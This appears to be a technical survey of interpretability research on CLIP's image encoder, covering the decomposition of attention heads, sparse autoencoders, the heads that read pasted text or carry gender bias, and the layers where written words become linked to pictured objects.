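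The decomposition can also make labels harder to interpret. It forces directions to be at right angles, even though related concepts such as red and orange need not be. This may be why the fifth writing direction of the colour head mixes yellow and blue, with concepts such as "navy look" and "colors blue yellow and red". The sign of each direction is arbitrary, because flipping the signs of both $u_k$ and $v_k$ leaves the matrix unchanged. A positive mixture describes only one end of a direction, but the head can write towards either end.

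### Removing directions instead of heads

To test the labels, Gentile and colleagues returned to Waterbirds, the dataset that puts some birds on misleading backgrounds. The last four layers contain 4,096 writing directions, too many to check by hand, so the language model GPT-5-mini rated each direction's five concepts from 1 to 5 for how closely they related to backgrounds or locations. The researchers then zeroed the strength of every direction rated 3 or higher.

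| Change to OpenCLIP's ViT-L/14 | Overall accuracy (%) | Worst-group accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.5 | 47.9 |
| Removing equally many random directions | 72.0 | 45.1 |
| Removing whole location heads | 81.8 | 68.0 |
| Removing location directions | 82.7 | 70.6 |

The random removals lowered accuracy, so the labels clearly identify relevant directions. The evidence that removing directions works better than removing heads is weaker, because the difference in worst-group accuracy is only 2.6 points and depends on how the heads are removed. This comparison deleted the heads' outputs completely. When Gandelsman and colleagues instead replaced the location heads' outputs with averages, they reached 72.9% on the same kind of encoder. Computing averages requires images, so removing directions may still be the better choice when none are available.

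Other edits had small effects. For three classification tasks, Gentile and colleagues strengthened directions related to the class names and weakened the rest. Accuracy rose from 76.5% to 77.5% on flowers, from 36.6% to 36.9% on aircraft and from 50.1% to 50.9% on textures. Changing the strengths at random lowered accuracy slightly.

They also tried to make CLIP retrieve safe content in response to violent or sexual queries by removing or reversing directions related to violent or sexual content. The success rate rose from 38.9% to 40.4% for image queries and from 29.3% to 29.5% for text queries. Safe-CLIP, a model trained for this purpose, reached 62.3% and 46.3%. Finding a direction that represents a concept is therefore not enough to remove the concept from the model's behaviour.

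### What fine-tuning changes

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a narrower task. Gentile and colleagues fine-tuned the value and output weights in the last four layers on pictures of flowers, pets or birds, then compared each head's writing directions before and after, using the similarity measure of Basile and colleagues. The directions hardly changed, and the same was true with LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that uses fewer resources by restricting how the weights can change.

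They then decomposed the difference between the old and new matrices. Most of the resulting directions had labels related to the task, such as "alpine flowers" for the flower dataset and "english bulldog" for pets. They concluded that fine-tuning mostly reweights existing directions instead of learning new ones.

The results fit this conclusion but don't prove it. A small change to a matrix usually leaves its strongest directions roughly in place, whether it reweights existing directions or adds weak new ones. If fine-tuning only reweighted existing directions, the difference matrix would have the same singular directions as the original. Task-related labels on the difference matrix's directions aren't evidence that they match the original's, because a new direction for bulldogs would also get such a label.

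ResiDual provides indirect support because it came close to the accuracy of full fine-tuning by only reweighting fixed components. Reweighting is therefore enough for these tasks, although ordinary fine-tuning may work differently.

### Sparse autoencoders

PCA and singular value decomposition give each head at most 64 directions, all at right angles. A sparse autoencoder has neither restriction. It is a small network that learns a large dictionary of directions, or features, and rebuilds each vector v from only a few of them:

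$$v\approx b+\sum_j a_j d_j,$$

where $d_j$ is a feature's direction, $a_j$ is its activation, and b is a constant vector. Training rewards accurate reconstruction while keeping most activations at zero. On CLIP, researchers usually apply sparse autoencoders to the residual stream, which combines the outputs of many heads and MLPs, so a feature does not belong to any one head.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on several layers of CLIP's ViT-L/14. They scored how focused each feature is by measuring the similarity between pairs of images with DINOv2, giving more weight to pairs in which both images activate the feature strongly. About 90% of the features scored higher than the original vector's coordinates, even when the autoencoder had only as many features as the vector had coordinates.

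These clearer features give a less accurate reconstruction. The reconstruction captured 31.3% of the variance with one active feature, 66.8% with up to 20, and 74.9% with 50.

Pach and colleagues also tested whether the features affect the behaviour of LLaVA, which takes its image tokens from CLIP. They asked LLaVA to describe a blank white image in one word while they set one feature at a time to a high value. They then measured the similarity, in CLIP's joint space, between the answer and the images that normally activate that feature. The average similarity rose from 0.212 to 0.259. For comparison, ImageNet pictures had a similarity of 0.283 with their own category names and 0.185 with random ones.

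The main weakness of sparse autoencoders is that retraining one from a different random start can give a different dictionary. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries of 12,288 features on CLIP's ViT-B/16 with three random starts. They counted a feature as consistent if its average cosine similarity with its counterparts in the other two runs was above 0.7. In a standard sparse autoencoder, only about 4,000 features were consistent.

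A standard sparse autoencoder calculates all activations in a single step, which is fast but inexact. Choi and colleagues instead search for the best activations for each vector before every update to the dictionary. This raised the number of consistent features to about 9,000, many of them more specific. For example, the standard method had one feature for beer bottles and similar objects, while theirs had separate features for bottle necks, bubbles and beer in glasses. Consistent features are not necessarily the ones the model uses, but in artificial data with known directions, methods that agreed more across runs also recovered the true directions better, with a correlation of 0.90.

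Unstable features may still contain some reliable information. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found across several models that these features have little effect individually but lie in small subspaces that recur from run to run. Each run divides these subspaces into different features.

Singular value decomposition can have a similar problem. The strengths are fixed for a given matrix, but if two are equal, any pair of perpendicular directions in the same plane is equally valid. If they are nearly equal, a tiny change to the weights can rotate both directions. Getting the same directions each time from a fixed model therefore does not make each one a natural unit.

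Naming the features is a separate problem. According to *Sparse CLIP* (2026), most sparse autoencoders for CLIP use only the image encoder and so lose the connection to text. *Sparse CLIP* instead makes the image and text vectors sparse during CLIP's training, so the features apply to both images and text.

### Language models as judges

Gentile and colleagues used GPT-5-mini for four judgments that are not equally reliable: how coherent their concept lists are, whether images fit a direction's label, which directions to remove, and whether the changes from fine-tuning fit the task.

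A coherence rating doesn't measure whether a label is correct. Five words for red make a coherent list even if the direction represents something else. The lists of most similar concepts, for example, were highly coherent but reproduced the directions poorly. COMP also favours similar concepts by design, so a high coherence rating partly reflects the algorithm rather than the model.

The Waterbirds test is stronger because, although GPT-5-mini chose the directions, the dataset's labels determined whether removing them helped. If the ratings had been meaningless, the result should have resembled the random removals.

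Pach and colleagues checked their automatic score against human ratings. They asked 71 people which of two sets of images looked more focused on one thing, using 1,000 pairs of sets. The majority answer agreed with the score 79% of the time. Agreement was 93.5% when the two sets' scores were far apart but only 55.7%, little better than chance, when they were close. Small differences in a language model's ratings are hard to interpret without such a comparison. The earlier counts of heads with a clear theme were also far higher when language models checked the labels than when people did.

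Better judges would not remove every source of error. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) points out that automatic labels depend on a fixed vocabulary and on what CLIP can represent. For example, some curated lists leave out violent and sexual terms, so no label drawn from them can correctly describe a direction that represents such content. A judge who sees only the resulting words cannot notice the omission.

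## Heads that respond to written text and to demographic traits

If a behaviour depends on a few attention heads, switching off those heads should change it without affecting the model's other abilities. Researchers have tried this on two known faults of CLIP. CLIP can label an object by a word next to it, so that it labels a cat as a goose when the word "goose" is pasted beside the cat. It also guesses people's jobs differently depending on whether they look male or female.

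### Finding text-reading heads with labelled examples

In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) first looked for heads that attend to written text. They added text along the bottom of 10,000 photographs. For each head, they measured the share of the class token's attention to patches that went to the patches with text. In ViT-B/16, a few heads, all in the second half of the network, scored far above the rest.

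A head can attend to text without affecting the label, so they then tested the heads one by one, starting with the highest share:

1. Set what the head adds to the class token to zero. The head still writes to the patch tokens as before.
2. Measure accuracy on pictures from 100 ImageNet categories, with and without a misleading word pasted in.
3. Leave the head switched off if accuracy with misleading words rises. Otherwise restore it.
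4. Go on to the next head. Stop when accuracy on ordinary pictures would fall by a full percentage point, or when ten heads in a row have not helped.

Hufe and colleagues then tested the edited encoders on new pictures and on a reading task in which CLIP picks from a short list the word shown in an image.

| OpenCLIP encoder | Heads switched off | Accuracy with misleading words (%) | Accuracy on ordinary images (%) | Accuracy at reading words (%) |
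|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 8 | 46.9 → 66.8 | 74.4 → 75.0 | 55.5 → 25.0 |
| ViT-L/14 | 29 | 51.9 → 72.2 | 79.8 → 79.5 | 65.8 → 35.5 |
| ViT-H/14 | 24 | 54.1 → 75.3 | 83.7 → 83.4 | 63.5 → 51.3 |
| ViT-g/14 | 29 | 46.7 → 68.8 | 83.2 → 82.6 | 65.1 → 51.4 |
| ViT-bigG/14 | 26 | 61.9 → 78.6 | 85.1 → 84.7 | 74.8 → 54.5 |

Object recognition hardly changed, but the encoders scored 12 to 31 points lower on reading. The heads carry information about useful text as well as misleading text, so Hufe and colleagues recommend the edited models only for tasks that don't need reading.

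The search kept a head switched off only if this helped on pictures with pasted words, so we would expect some gain on similar pictures. Results on other kinds of picture are better evidence. The search did not use RTA-100, a set of 1,000 pictures with misleading words, and accuracy on it rose by 12 to 17 points. Hufe and colleagues also repeated the search on a version of ViT-L/14 adapted to skin lesions. Added words had lowered its accuracy on a melanoma dataset from 84.1% to 62.1%, and switching off the selected heads raised it to 81.4%.

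Detecting text with a separate program and blurring it is a simpler and more effective defence than this method. On images with misleading words, it gave higher accuracy on all five encoders (79.6% against 68.8% on ViT-g/14), and it kept ordinary accuracy within 0.3 points of the original. But blurring has to run on every image, and it doesn't help explain how CLIP works.

Hufe and colleagues also varied the heads' influence gradually. The more the class token attends to itself, the less it attends to the patches. Raising this self-attention in the selected heads made the model less likely to predict the written word as the label, and lowering it made that prediction more likely. This is stronger evidence than removal alone because the effect goes in both directions. One of these heads, head 5 of layer 6 in ViT-B/16, also attended more to the patches of some ordinary ImageNet photographs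 than others, and the photographs with high attention contained watermarks and copyright tags.

### Finding them without labels

Attention weights show how much a head takes from a patch, but not what it takes. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, a paper from July 2026, combine the two. They draw a random direction u in the space of a head's value vectors, which hold what the head reads from each token. The head's output along u is

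$$F(u)=\sum_j \alpha_j\,(v_j\cdot u),$$

where $v_j$ is the value vector of token j and $\alpha_j$ is its attention weight. They then calculate how F changes if the head attends slightly more to token j. The weights must still add up to one, so the other tokens get less, and the result is

$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial s_j}=\alpha_j\,\big(v_j\cdot u-F(u)\big),$$

where $s_j$ is the token's attention score before normalisation. A token gets a positive value if it contributes more along u than the head's average.

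Suppose the class token gives a weight of 0.2 to itself, 0.3 to a patch with a word and 0.5 to a patch with a cat. If their dot products with u are 0, 4 and 1, then F = 0.2 × 0 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.7. The word patch gets 0.3 × (4 − 1.7) = 0.69 and the cat patch gets 0.5 × (1 − 1.7) = −0.35. The head attends more to the cat than to the word, but its output along u comes mainly from the word.

The head's score compares the average positive value on text patches with the average on all other patches:

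$$\text{score}=\frac{\text{text}}{\text{text}+\text{other}}.$$

Liu and colleagues average this over many random directions (16 for each dimension of the head) and 1,280 images with words added in the margins. Together, the directions measure how much the text patches stand out in what the head moves, even if no single direction means anything. The researchers know where the text is because they added it, and they don't need to know what the images show.

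They examined the last fifth of the layers and selected heads that scored more than about one standard deviation above their layer's average. In these heads, they redirected all of the class token's attention to itself. These are the results on RTA-100:

| OpenCLIP encoder | CLIP picks the pictured object (%) | CLIP picks the written word (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 56.3 → 68.7 | 30.8 → 12.6 |
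| ViT-L/14 | 54.6 → 68.9 | 39.0 → 21.2 |
| ViT-H/14 | 53.4 → 76.2 | 42.0 → 14.4 |
| ViT-g/14 | 50.3 → 68.8 | 45.8 → 23.4 |
| ViT-bigG/14 | 61.0 → 75.7 | 32.5 → 15.3 |

Average accuracy on ordinary images fell from 81.5% to 81.0%. In ViT-H/14, a threshold of one standard deviation selected 15 heads and gave 76.3% accuracy on RTA-100. A stricter threshold selected only 4 heads but still achieved more than half of the gain, with 66.5% accuracy. A looser threshold selected 24 heads and gave 75.9%, so the nine extra heads did not improve accuracy.

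In November 2026, the same researchers published *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, which can find the heads without adding text to the images. It trains a sparse dictionary, similar to a sparse autoencoder, with separate features for each head. For every feature, it takes the images that activate the feature most and measures how similar they are in CLIP's joint space. The images for a writing feature may show a book, a bottle and a street sign, so they resemble each other less than the images for a Siamese cat feature do. The method classifies heads whose features have unusually dissimilar images as text-reading heads.

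Suppressing these heads raised average accuracy on RTA-100 from 55.1% to 69.9% over the same five encoders, and lowered ordinary accuracy from 81.5% to 80.5%. Most of the loss came from ViT-bigG/14, whose accuracy fell 3.3 points. Suppressing a head only when its output was unusually strong for an image reduced that loss to 0.4 points, but also shrank the gain on images with misleading words. The paper leaves for future work how suppression affects the models' ability to read text.

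The similarity method fails if the images contain too few different words, because CLIP places images with the same word close together. When the researchers chose the added words from a list of only five, the correlation between a head's score and the effect of suppressing it fell from 0.61 to 0.17 in ViT-B/16, and from 0.28 to zero in ViT-H/14.

They also tested what the July method's score responds to. In ViT-B/16, scrambled letters gave almost the same ranking of heads as real words (a correlation of 0.98), and in ViT-H/14 the two rankings were similar (0.79). The score therefore picks out heads that respond to the look of writing, whether or not it forms real words. In ViT-B/16, even a blank border gave a ranking that predicted the effects of suppressing heads fairly well, so some of the model's "text" heads may respond to borders in general.

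### How well do random heads do?

*Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* checks that the choice of heads matters by comparing the set chosen by image similarity with 20 random sets per encoder, each of the same size and drawn from the same late layers. The test images are ImageNet photographs to which an image generator added misleading words, for example on neon signs or billboards.

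| OpenCLIP encoder | Gain from selected heads (points) | Average gain from random heads (points) | Best of 20 random sets (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 18.6 | −5.1 | 11.8 |
| ViT-L/14 | 14.6 | −0.8 | 11.7 |
| ViT-H/14 | 23.3 | 7.9 | 16.5 |
| ViT-g/14 | 18.5 | 4.8 | 16.4 |
| ViT-bigG/14 | 12.8 | −3.7 | 12.6 |

The selected heads did better than every random set, though only by 0.2 points on ViT-bigG/14. Random sets also hurt ordinary accuracy more, lowering it by 4 to 12 points on average. Averaging the results over random sets would have hidden how close the best ones came. Some random sets probably included text-reading heads by chance.

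Finding a good group of heads is also easier than finding the ones that matter individually. The correlation between a head's similarity score and the effect of suppressing that head alone was 0.71 in ViT-B/16 but 0.40 in ViT-H/14.

In models that generate text, the choice of heads mattered less. The researchers selected heads in the image encoder of Google's Gemma-3 12B and asked the model questions about pictures containing misleading words. On the easiest questions, accuracy rose from 50.7% to 51.7% with the selected heads switched off, and to 51.8% with random heads switched off, so the gain is not evidence that the method found the right heads. Switching off the selected heads worked better than switching off random ones only on the hardest questions, where accuracy was 46.9% against 46.0%, and the unchanged model scored 46.7%.

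### A bias audit over 42 professions

*Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder* (Yasser, Phunjanna and colleagues, 2026) uses 25,416 photographs of people in 42 professions, with labels for apparent gender and age. OpenCLIP's ViT-L/14 identified the profession correctly in 64.3% of the photographs. It misclassified 78.2% of the female doctors as nurses, compared with 39.4% of the male doctors.

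To find the heads behind such differences, they combined the decomposition with concept directions taken from text:

1. For each head and profession, average the head's direct contribution over all pictures of that profession.
2. For each profession and each demographic group, average the vectors of five phrases, such as "Woman" and "Female person".
3. Measure the cosine similarity between the head's average and each of these text vectors. Select the head if one demographic group clearly leads the others and the similarity to the profession isn't negligible.
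4. Try 2,400 combinations of thresholds for "clearly" and "negligible". Use the one that reduces bias most when the selected heads are mean-ablated, provided that accuracy doesn't fall.

They measure bias with Cramér's V, which compares the predictions for men and women in the same profession. It is 0 if both groups get the same mix of predicted jobs and 1 if gender and prediction are as closely linked as possible. For two groups with N pictures in total, $V=\sqrt{\chi^2/N}$, where χ² measures how far the counts differ from those expected if gender made no difference.

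The method selected four heads for gender: heads 2 and 10 of layer 21, head 14 of layer 22 and head 4 of layer 23. The last had by far the largest effect on doctors.

| Heads removed | V for doctors | Women called doctor (%) | Women called nurse (%) | Men called doctor (%) | Men called nurse (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.399 | 13.4 | 78.2 | 37.2 | 39.4 |
| Layer 23, head 4 | 0.237 | 26.3 | 60.9 | 38.3 | 37.8 |
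| All four | 0.212 | 29.6 | 55.3 | 38.3 | 36.7 |

Yasser and colleagues attribute 87% of the reduction to head 4 by dividing its separate effect (0.162) by the combined effect (0.187). But the four separate effects add up to 0.246, so they overlap and can't be read as shares of the total.

Across the 19 professions with a significant gender difference, average V fell from 0.381 to 0.362, so most of the bias remained. Overall accuracy rose slightly, to 64.7%, with gains for 11 of the 19 professions and losses for 7. The largest loss was 5.4 points, for nurses. The heads had helped CLIP recognise nurses for the same reason they led it to mistake female doctors for nurses. Yasser and colleagues therefore present ablation as a diagnostic tool rather than a way to remove bias.

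The control experiment removed four random heads from the same layers, ten times. Average V stayed at 0.381, with a standard deviation of 0.002. This shows that the selected heads matter more than typical ones, but the comparison isn't entirely fair because the selection thresholds came from a search for the lowest bias on the same photographs. Choosing the heads on half of the photographs and testing them on the other half would fix this.

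The method did not work for age. Removing the three heads it selected lowered average V from 0.224 to 0.222, while removing random heads raised it to 0.226. The age difference was largest for guards, where CLIP recognised 89.3% of the young ones and 44.8% of the older ones. Removing the selected heads didn't help the older guards, and V rose from 0.238 to 0.247, but there were only 29 pictures of older guards. Yasser and colleagues leave open that information about age may be spread over many heads, or that the text phrases may be poor at finding it.

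Head 4 of layer 23 was on both lists. Removing it reduced gender bias for doctors but increased age bias for guards, so the head affects more than gender bias.

### The Concept Consistency Score

Madasu and colleagues also include the same head in their count of heads with a clear theme. A head's Concept Consistency Score is the number of its top five TextSpan texts that fit its theme. In OpenCLIP's ViT-L/14, head 4 of layer 23 scored 5, with the theme "People".

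Madasu and colleagues had shown that accuracy depends on the heads that score 5. They then switched off the same heads to test whether those heads also contribute to bias. They had six CLIP models rank faces from the dataset FairFace for neutral texts about 104 occupations, such as "A photo of doctor". Skew measures how over-represented the most over-represented group is among the top 900 faces. The table also gives accuracy on ImageNet-A, a dataset of photographs that image classifiers tend to misclassify.

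| Encoder | ImageNet-A accuracy (%) | Race skew | Gender skew |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI ViT-B/32 | 31.5 → 20.2 | 61.8 → 60.5 | 41.2 → 41.1 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 | 5.0 → 4.6 | 49.2 → 48.3 | 21.4 → 21.0 |
| OpenAI ViT-B/16 | 49.9 → 25.5 | 64.6 → 55.6 | 40.2 → 38.2 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 | 38.0 → 25.3 | 59.2 → 56.7 | 43.6 → 43.1 |
| OpenAI ViT-L/14 | 70.4 → 68.2 | 59.3 → 59.8 | 34.7 → 32.2 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 | 53.8 → 42.4 | 61.9 → 55.6 | 43.0 → 39.2 |

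Skew fell in all but one case, though often only slightly. Madasu and colleagues conclude that the heads that matter most for accuracy also amplify social bias. They attribute this to CLIP's training on uncurated pairs of images and text, in which people's appearance is correlated with their occupation. A head that consistently represents one theme would pick up such correlations along with the useful information.

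Skew may have fallen simply because the damage to CLIP made its rankings more random. If CLIP ranked the faces at random, the top 900 would have about the same mix of people as the whole dataset, and skew would be close to zero. The encoder that lost the most accuracy, OpenAI's ViT-B/16, also had the largest fall in race skew, and the two that lost the least had the smallest changes. Madasu and colleagues compared these heads with randomly chosen ones for accuracy, but not for bias.

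### What an ablation can locate

Even a well-controlled ablation may identify only one contributor to a biased score. A caption's score is the dot product of the image vector and a text vector, so the bias can come from either vector. Suppose a head correctly writes 0.3 along a "woman" direction, and the text vector for "nurse" has a component of 0.4 in that direction, against 0.1 for "doctor". The head then adds 0.12 to the "nurse" score and 0.03 to the "doctor" score. Removing the head would reduce the bias, but so would correcting the text vectors. The head's information is accurate, and the association between women and nursing comes from the text encoder.

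The text-reading heads move information about a word to the class token, but earlier layers have already processed the patches that contain the word. The ablation by Hufe and colleagues therefore locates a route into CLIP's image vector, but CLIP may recognise the word somewhere else. The ablation also leaves intact what the heads write to the patch tokens. Hufe and colleagues point out that models such as LLaVA also use those tokens, so the word can still reach the language model.

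A failed ablation is also hard to interpret. Removing the age heads may have had little effect because other heads carry the same information, as backup heads do in language models. Causal tracing could help because it tests whether a head's output is enough to change the result. For written text, researchers could copy the selected heads' outputs from a picture with a misleading word into a run on the same picture without the word, and check whether CLIP picks that word.

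## At which layer the image encoder links written words to pictured objects

When CLIP labels a cat as a goose because of a word written in the image, its image encoder has given the word a vector that matches the caption "goose". *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP* (2022) tested whether written words also match pictures of the things they name. It used only the image encoder to match, for example, a photograph of a playground with a picture of the word "playground". The matches were less accurate than with text passed through the text encoder, but far better than chance.

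Karki, Vázquez and Kementchedjhieva (2026), in *Reading Between the Layers*, looked for the layer where this link appears.

### Training on photographs, testing on words

Karki and colleagues took photographs of 143 kinds of object, 50 of each, and made pictures of the objects' names in various fonts, sizes and backgrounds. For every layer of an encoder, they then did the following:

1. Record the layer's vectors for all the pictures, without changing the encoder.
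2. Train a linear probe to name the object in the photographs.
3. Test the probe on the pictures of words. It should assign a picture of the word "horse" to the category of horses.
4. Swap the roles of photographs and words, and average the two results.

The probe can succeed only if the same features of the vectors distinguish horses from other categories in both kinds of picture. For comparison, Karki and colleagues also trained and tested some probes only on photographs and others only on words.

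Their tests have different numbers of possible answers, so they corrected accuracy for chance:

$$\text{score}=\frac{\text{accuracy}-\text{chance}}{100-\text{chance}}.$$

Chance accuracy gives a score of 0 and perfect accuracy gives 1. An accuracy of 50% gives a score of 0.50 with 143 categories, where chance is 0.7%, but only 0.33 with four categories, where chance is 25%.

The comparison covered three encoders of about one billion parameters. One was the ViT-H/14 from MetaCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP. The other two, DINO and MAE, learned from images alone. DINO learns to give similar vectors to altered versions of the same image, and MAE learns to fill in hidden patches.

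In CLIP, object recognition began to rise steeply at about 40% of the encoder's depth and word recognition at about 60%. Transfer between photographs and words rose noticeably only after 90%, in roughly the last three of the encoder's 32 layers. These layers are also among those whose attention heads have the largest direct effect on the image vector. Tests with ImageNet's 1,000 categories gave the same order, as did a search by cosine similarity, which needs no probe.

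DINO and MAE recognised both objects and words well by 60% to 70% of their depth, but transfer between the two stayed near chance in every layer, so recognising both is not enough to link them.

CLIP's training may explain why the link comes so late. Karki and colleagues cite an estimate that about half of CLIP's training images contain written text, and that most captions of these images repeat it. Training therefore moves the vectors of both photographs of horses and pictures of the word "horse" towards those of captions that mention horses. But the loss compares only final vectors, so the two kinds of picture don't need to have similar vectors in earlier layers.

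Transfer could also fail in earlier layers because of a constant offset between photographs and pictures of text, like the modality gap between images and captions. Subtracting the average vector for each kind of image before training the probe would show how much of the rise in transfer in later layers comes from removing this offset.

### "Horse" and "house"

To check that CLIP was not just matching the rough shape of a word, Karki and colleagues compared photographs with pairs of words that differ by one letter, such as "horse" and "house" or "goose" and "noose". They did this for 90 categories and measured

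$$\Delta=\cos(\text{photograph},\text{correct word})-\cos(\text{photograph},\text{similar word}).$$

In the early and middle layers, both words were about equally similar to the photograph in all three encoders. In CLIP's deepest layers, both similarities fell, but the similarity to the correct word fell less, so Δ became positive. DINO and MAE showed no such difference.

This rules out a match based only on rough word shape, but Δ would also be positive if the encoder had learned to associate one exact spelling with one kind of object. It could learn this if the word "horse" often appears with horses in the training data and "house" does not.

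### Counts, sizes and directions

Karki and colleagues also tested whether the link extends to short phrases. They made pictures of fruit on plain backgrounds and had each encoder match them with pictures of written phrases such as "3 apples", "tiny orange" or "apple right of banana". CLIP's accuracy was low but rose well above chance in the deepest layers. It did best on counts, worse on sizes and worst on directions.

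The count and size tests can be compared fairly because each had 80 labels, combining 20 fruits with four counts or sizes. The direction test had 1,520 labels and required the encoder to recognise two fruits, so lower accuracy was to be expected. It also included pairs of labels that describe the same scene, such as "apple right of banana" and "banana left of apple", so even a perfect encoder would have no basis for choosing between them.

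Karki and colleagues suggest that CLIP does poorly on directions because web captions rarely specify them. That may be true, but the difference between this test and the other two makes the problem look worse than it is.

### Spelling, then grammar, then meaning

A further set of probes tested what each layer reveals about a written word:

| Information | What the probes had to predict | Where CLIP's layers revealed it |
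|---|---|---|
| Spelling | Whether the word contains a given letter, and how long it is | Early |
| Grammar | Whether it is a noun, verb, adjective or adverb | Most clearly in the middle |
| Meaning | Which of ten categories it belongs to, such as fruit or tools, and whether it is concrete or abstract | At about 90% of the depth |

DINO and MAE also revealed spelling, but their layers contained much less information about grammar and almost none about meaning.

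A probe can estimate a word's length from the width of the writing without recognising any letters. Karki and colleagues therefore replaced each word with a blank rectangle whose width depended on the number of letters, and subtracted the rectangles' score from the words' score. Abstract words tend to be longer than concrete ones, so in the test of concrete and abstract words they made the same subtraction and also matched the two groups for word length.

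The rectangles don't help with grammar, where spelling gives clues. Many English adverbs end in "-ly", for example, so a probe could identify them from their last letters. A second grammar test is more convincing because it used words that can belong to several classes. Each picture showed a five-word phrase with one word circled, and the probe had to classify that word. CLIP again did better than DINO and MAE, but its score kept rising in the deeper layers, so the peak in the middle layers may apply only to single words.

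Wang and Ma (2025), in *Textural or Textual*, compared words that look different but mean the same with words that look similar but differ in meaning. They also found clear differences in meaning only in the final block of the network. However, they attribute most of the improvement in later layers to the network getting better at telling spellings apart. Karki and colleagues agree that spelling matters a great deal in earlier layers, but argue that CLIP's last layers also represent meaning. The transfer from words to photographs supports their argument, since a photograph of a horse has no spelling.

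### What changes at seven billion parameters

Among the DINO encoders, scaling from 300 million to 2 billion parameters mainly improved the information about spelling. The 7-billion-parameter encoder was the first whose deep layers showed clear transfer between photographs and words. Those layers also contained much more information about meaning, and word recognition stayed strong through the last layer instead of declining as it did in the smaller encoders. This encoder could also match some fruit pictures with phrases, though less well than CLIP.

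Size may not be the main reason, because the largest encoder also had more training. Karki and colleagues say it was trained on a larger set of 8 billion images. But Fan, Tong and colleagues, who trained the model, report in *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning* (2025) that it saw 8 billion samples from the same 2 billion images, or about four passes instead of one.

Fan and colleagues also measured how closely the way their encoders organised images resembled the way a language model organised the captions. Increasing the encoder from 1 to 7 billion parameters raised the resemblance slightly, and training the 7-billion model for longer raised it most. Testing 7-billion encoders with shorter training would show whether the transfer to written words also depends more on training length than on size.

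Fan and colleagues trained 2-billion-parameter DINO encoders on different sets of images, then connected each encoder to a language model and asked questions about documents and charts. Accuracy was 26.8% after training on all images, 33.2% after training only on images with writing, and 40.4% after training only on charts, tables and documents. A CLIP encoder of the same size reached 36.1%.

Karki and colleagues found that these selected images improved transfer between words and photographs only modestly, and it remained far below CLIP's. An encoder can therefore provide better information for reading than CLIP does while linking words to objects less well. The language model can make that link itself when it learns to answer questions.

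An encoder trained without captions may learn what written words mean because web images often show objects together with their names, for example on packaging or signs. DINO is trained to give similar vectors to different versions of an image, so if one version shows mainly the name and another mainly the object, training would make their vectors more similar. None of these studies tested this explanation.

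### Why middle layers are better for other tasks

Earlier layers are better than the last ones for some tasks. In *Perception Encoder*, Bolya, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a 50-layer encoder with CLIP's method and tested the vectors from each layer on other tasks. They also tested OpenAI's 24-layer ViT-L/14.

| Task | CLIP ViT-L/14, best layer | CLIP ViT-L/14, last layer | Perception Encoder, best layer | Perception Encoder, last layer |
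|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking objects in video (score) | 39.4 (layer 17) | 37.1 | 56.8 (layer 32) | 42.8 |
| Segmentation (mIoU) | 39.4 (layer 19) | 38.3 | 41.5 (layer 44) | 38.6 |
| Estimating depth (error, lower is better) | 0.366 (layer 19) | 0.397 | 0.249 (layer 39) | 0.309 |

The attention maps suggest why tracking got worse after layer 32. Until then, patches attended mainly to nearby patches. From layer 33 on, all patches attended strongly to a few background tokens, which collect information about the whole image, much like the high-norm tokens in DINOv2. Tracking in this test matched patches directly between video frames, so it needed precise local information. Segmentation and depth estimation used trained decoders and benefited from some global information, so their best layers came later.

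The last layers can also lose information that a language model needs. Bolya and colleagues connected different layers of their encoder to a language model and trained both the connection and the encoder. On questions about documents and charts, layer 47 gave an average score of 65.9, while layer 50, the last, gave 56.6. The last layer was slightly better for captioning, which is closer to CLIP's own training.

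In *Rethinking Visual Layer Selection in Multimodal LLMs*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested every layer of OpenAI's ViT-L/14 by training a small language model on each layer's output. TextVQA consists of questions about writing in photographs, and CV-Bench tests spatial relations and depth.

| Layer (of 24) | TextVQA (%) | CV-Bench (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 16.6 | 41.8 |
| 18 | 31.4 | 47.3 |
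| 19 | 18.3 | 45.7 |
| 20 | 32.1 | 47.3 |
| 23 | 33.7 | 44.3 |
| 24 | 30.6 | 46.7 |

Answering questions about written text required late layers, though not the last, while accuracy on spatial questions was slightly higher with layers 18 and 20. Small differences between these scores mean little. Layer 19 scored far below both neighbouring layers on TextVQA. This drop is hard to explain by a change in what the encoder represents and may reflect unstable training.

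These results don't conflict with the late link between words and objects, because the tests measure different things. Suppose a middle layer has four coordinates, for a pictured horse, a pictured dog, the word "horse" and the word "dog". A probe trained only on photographs uses the first two coordinates. Pictures of words have zeros there, so the probe does no better than chance on them. A language model trained on both kinds of picture can use all four coordinates and answer questions about either. If a later layer combines the two horse coordinates into one and the two dog coordinates into another, a probe trained on photographs there will also work on pictures of words, but the layer no longer shows whether the horse was pictured or written.

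Which layers are most useful also depends on training. After Bolya and colleagues trained their encoder further together with a language model, the last layer became the best one for every category of question they tested, including locating a described object, even though the extra training contained no examples of that task. The middle layers already had good features, and the extra training made them available at the output.

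### Models that never trained together

CLIP's two encoders learn to match each other. In their 2024 Platonic Representation Hypothesis, Huh and colleagues proposed that vision and language models also become more alike when trained separately, because both learn about the same world.

Separately trained models have different spaces, so taking the cosine similarity between an image vector from one and a caption vector from the other would be meaningless. Researchers instead compare which items are neighbours in each space. For each of n image-caption pairs, they find the k images nearest to the image in the vision model and the k captions nearest to the caption in the language model. The score for pair i is

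$$s_i=\frac{|N_i^{\text{image}}\cap N_i^{\text{text}}|}{k},$$

where the two sets contain the numbers of the neighbouring pairs. If k is 10 and three of the ten neighbours are the same, the score is 0.3. The overall score is the average over all pairs.

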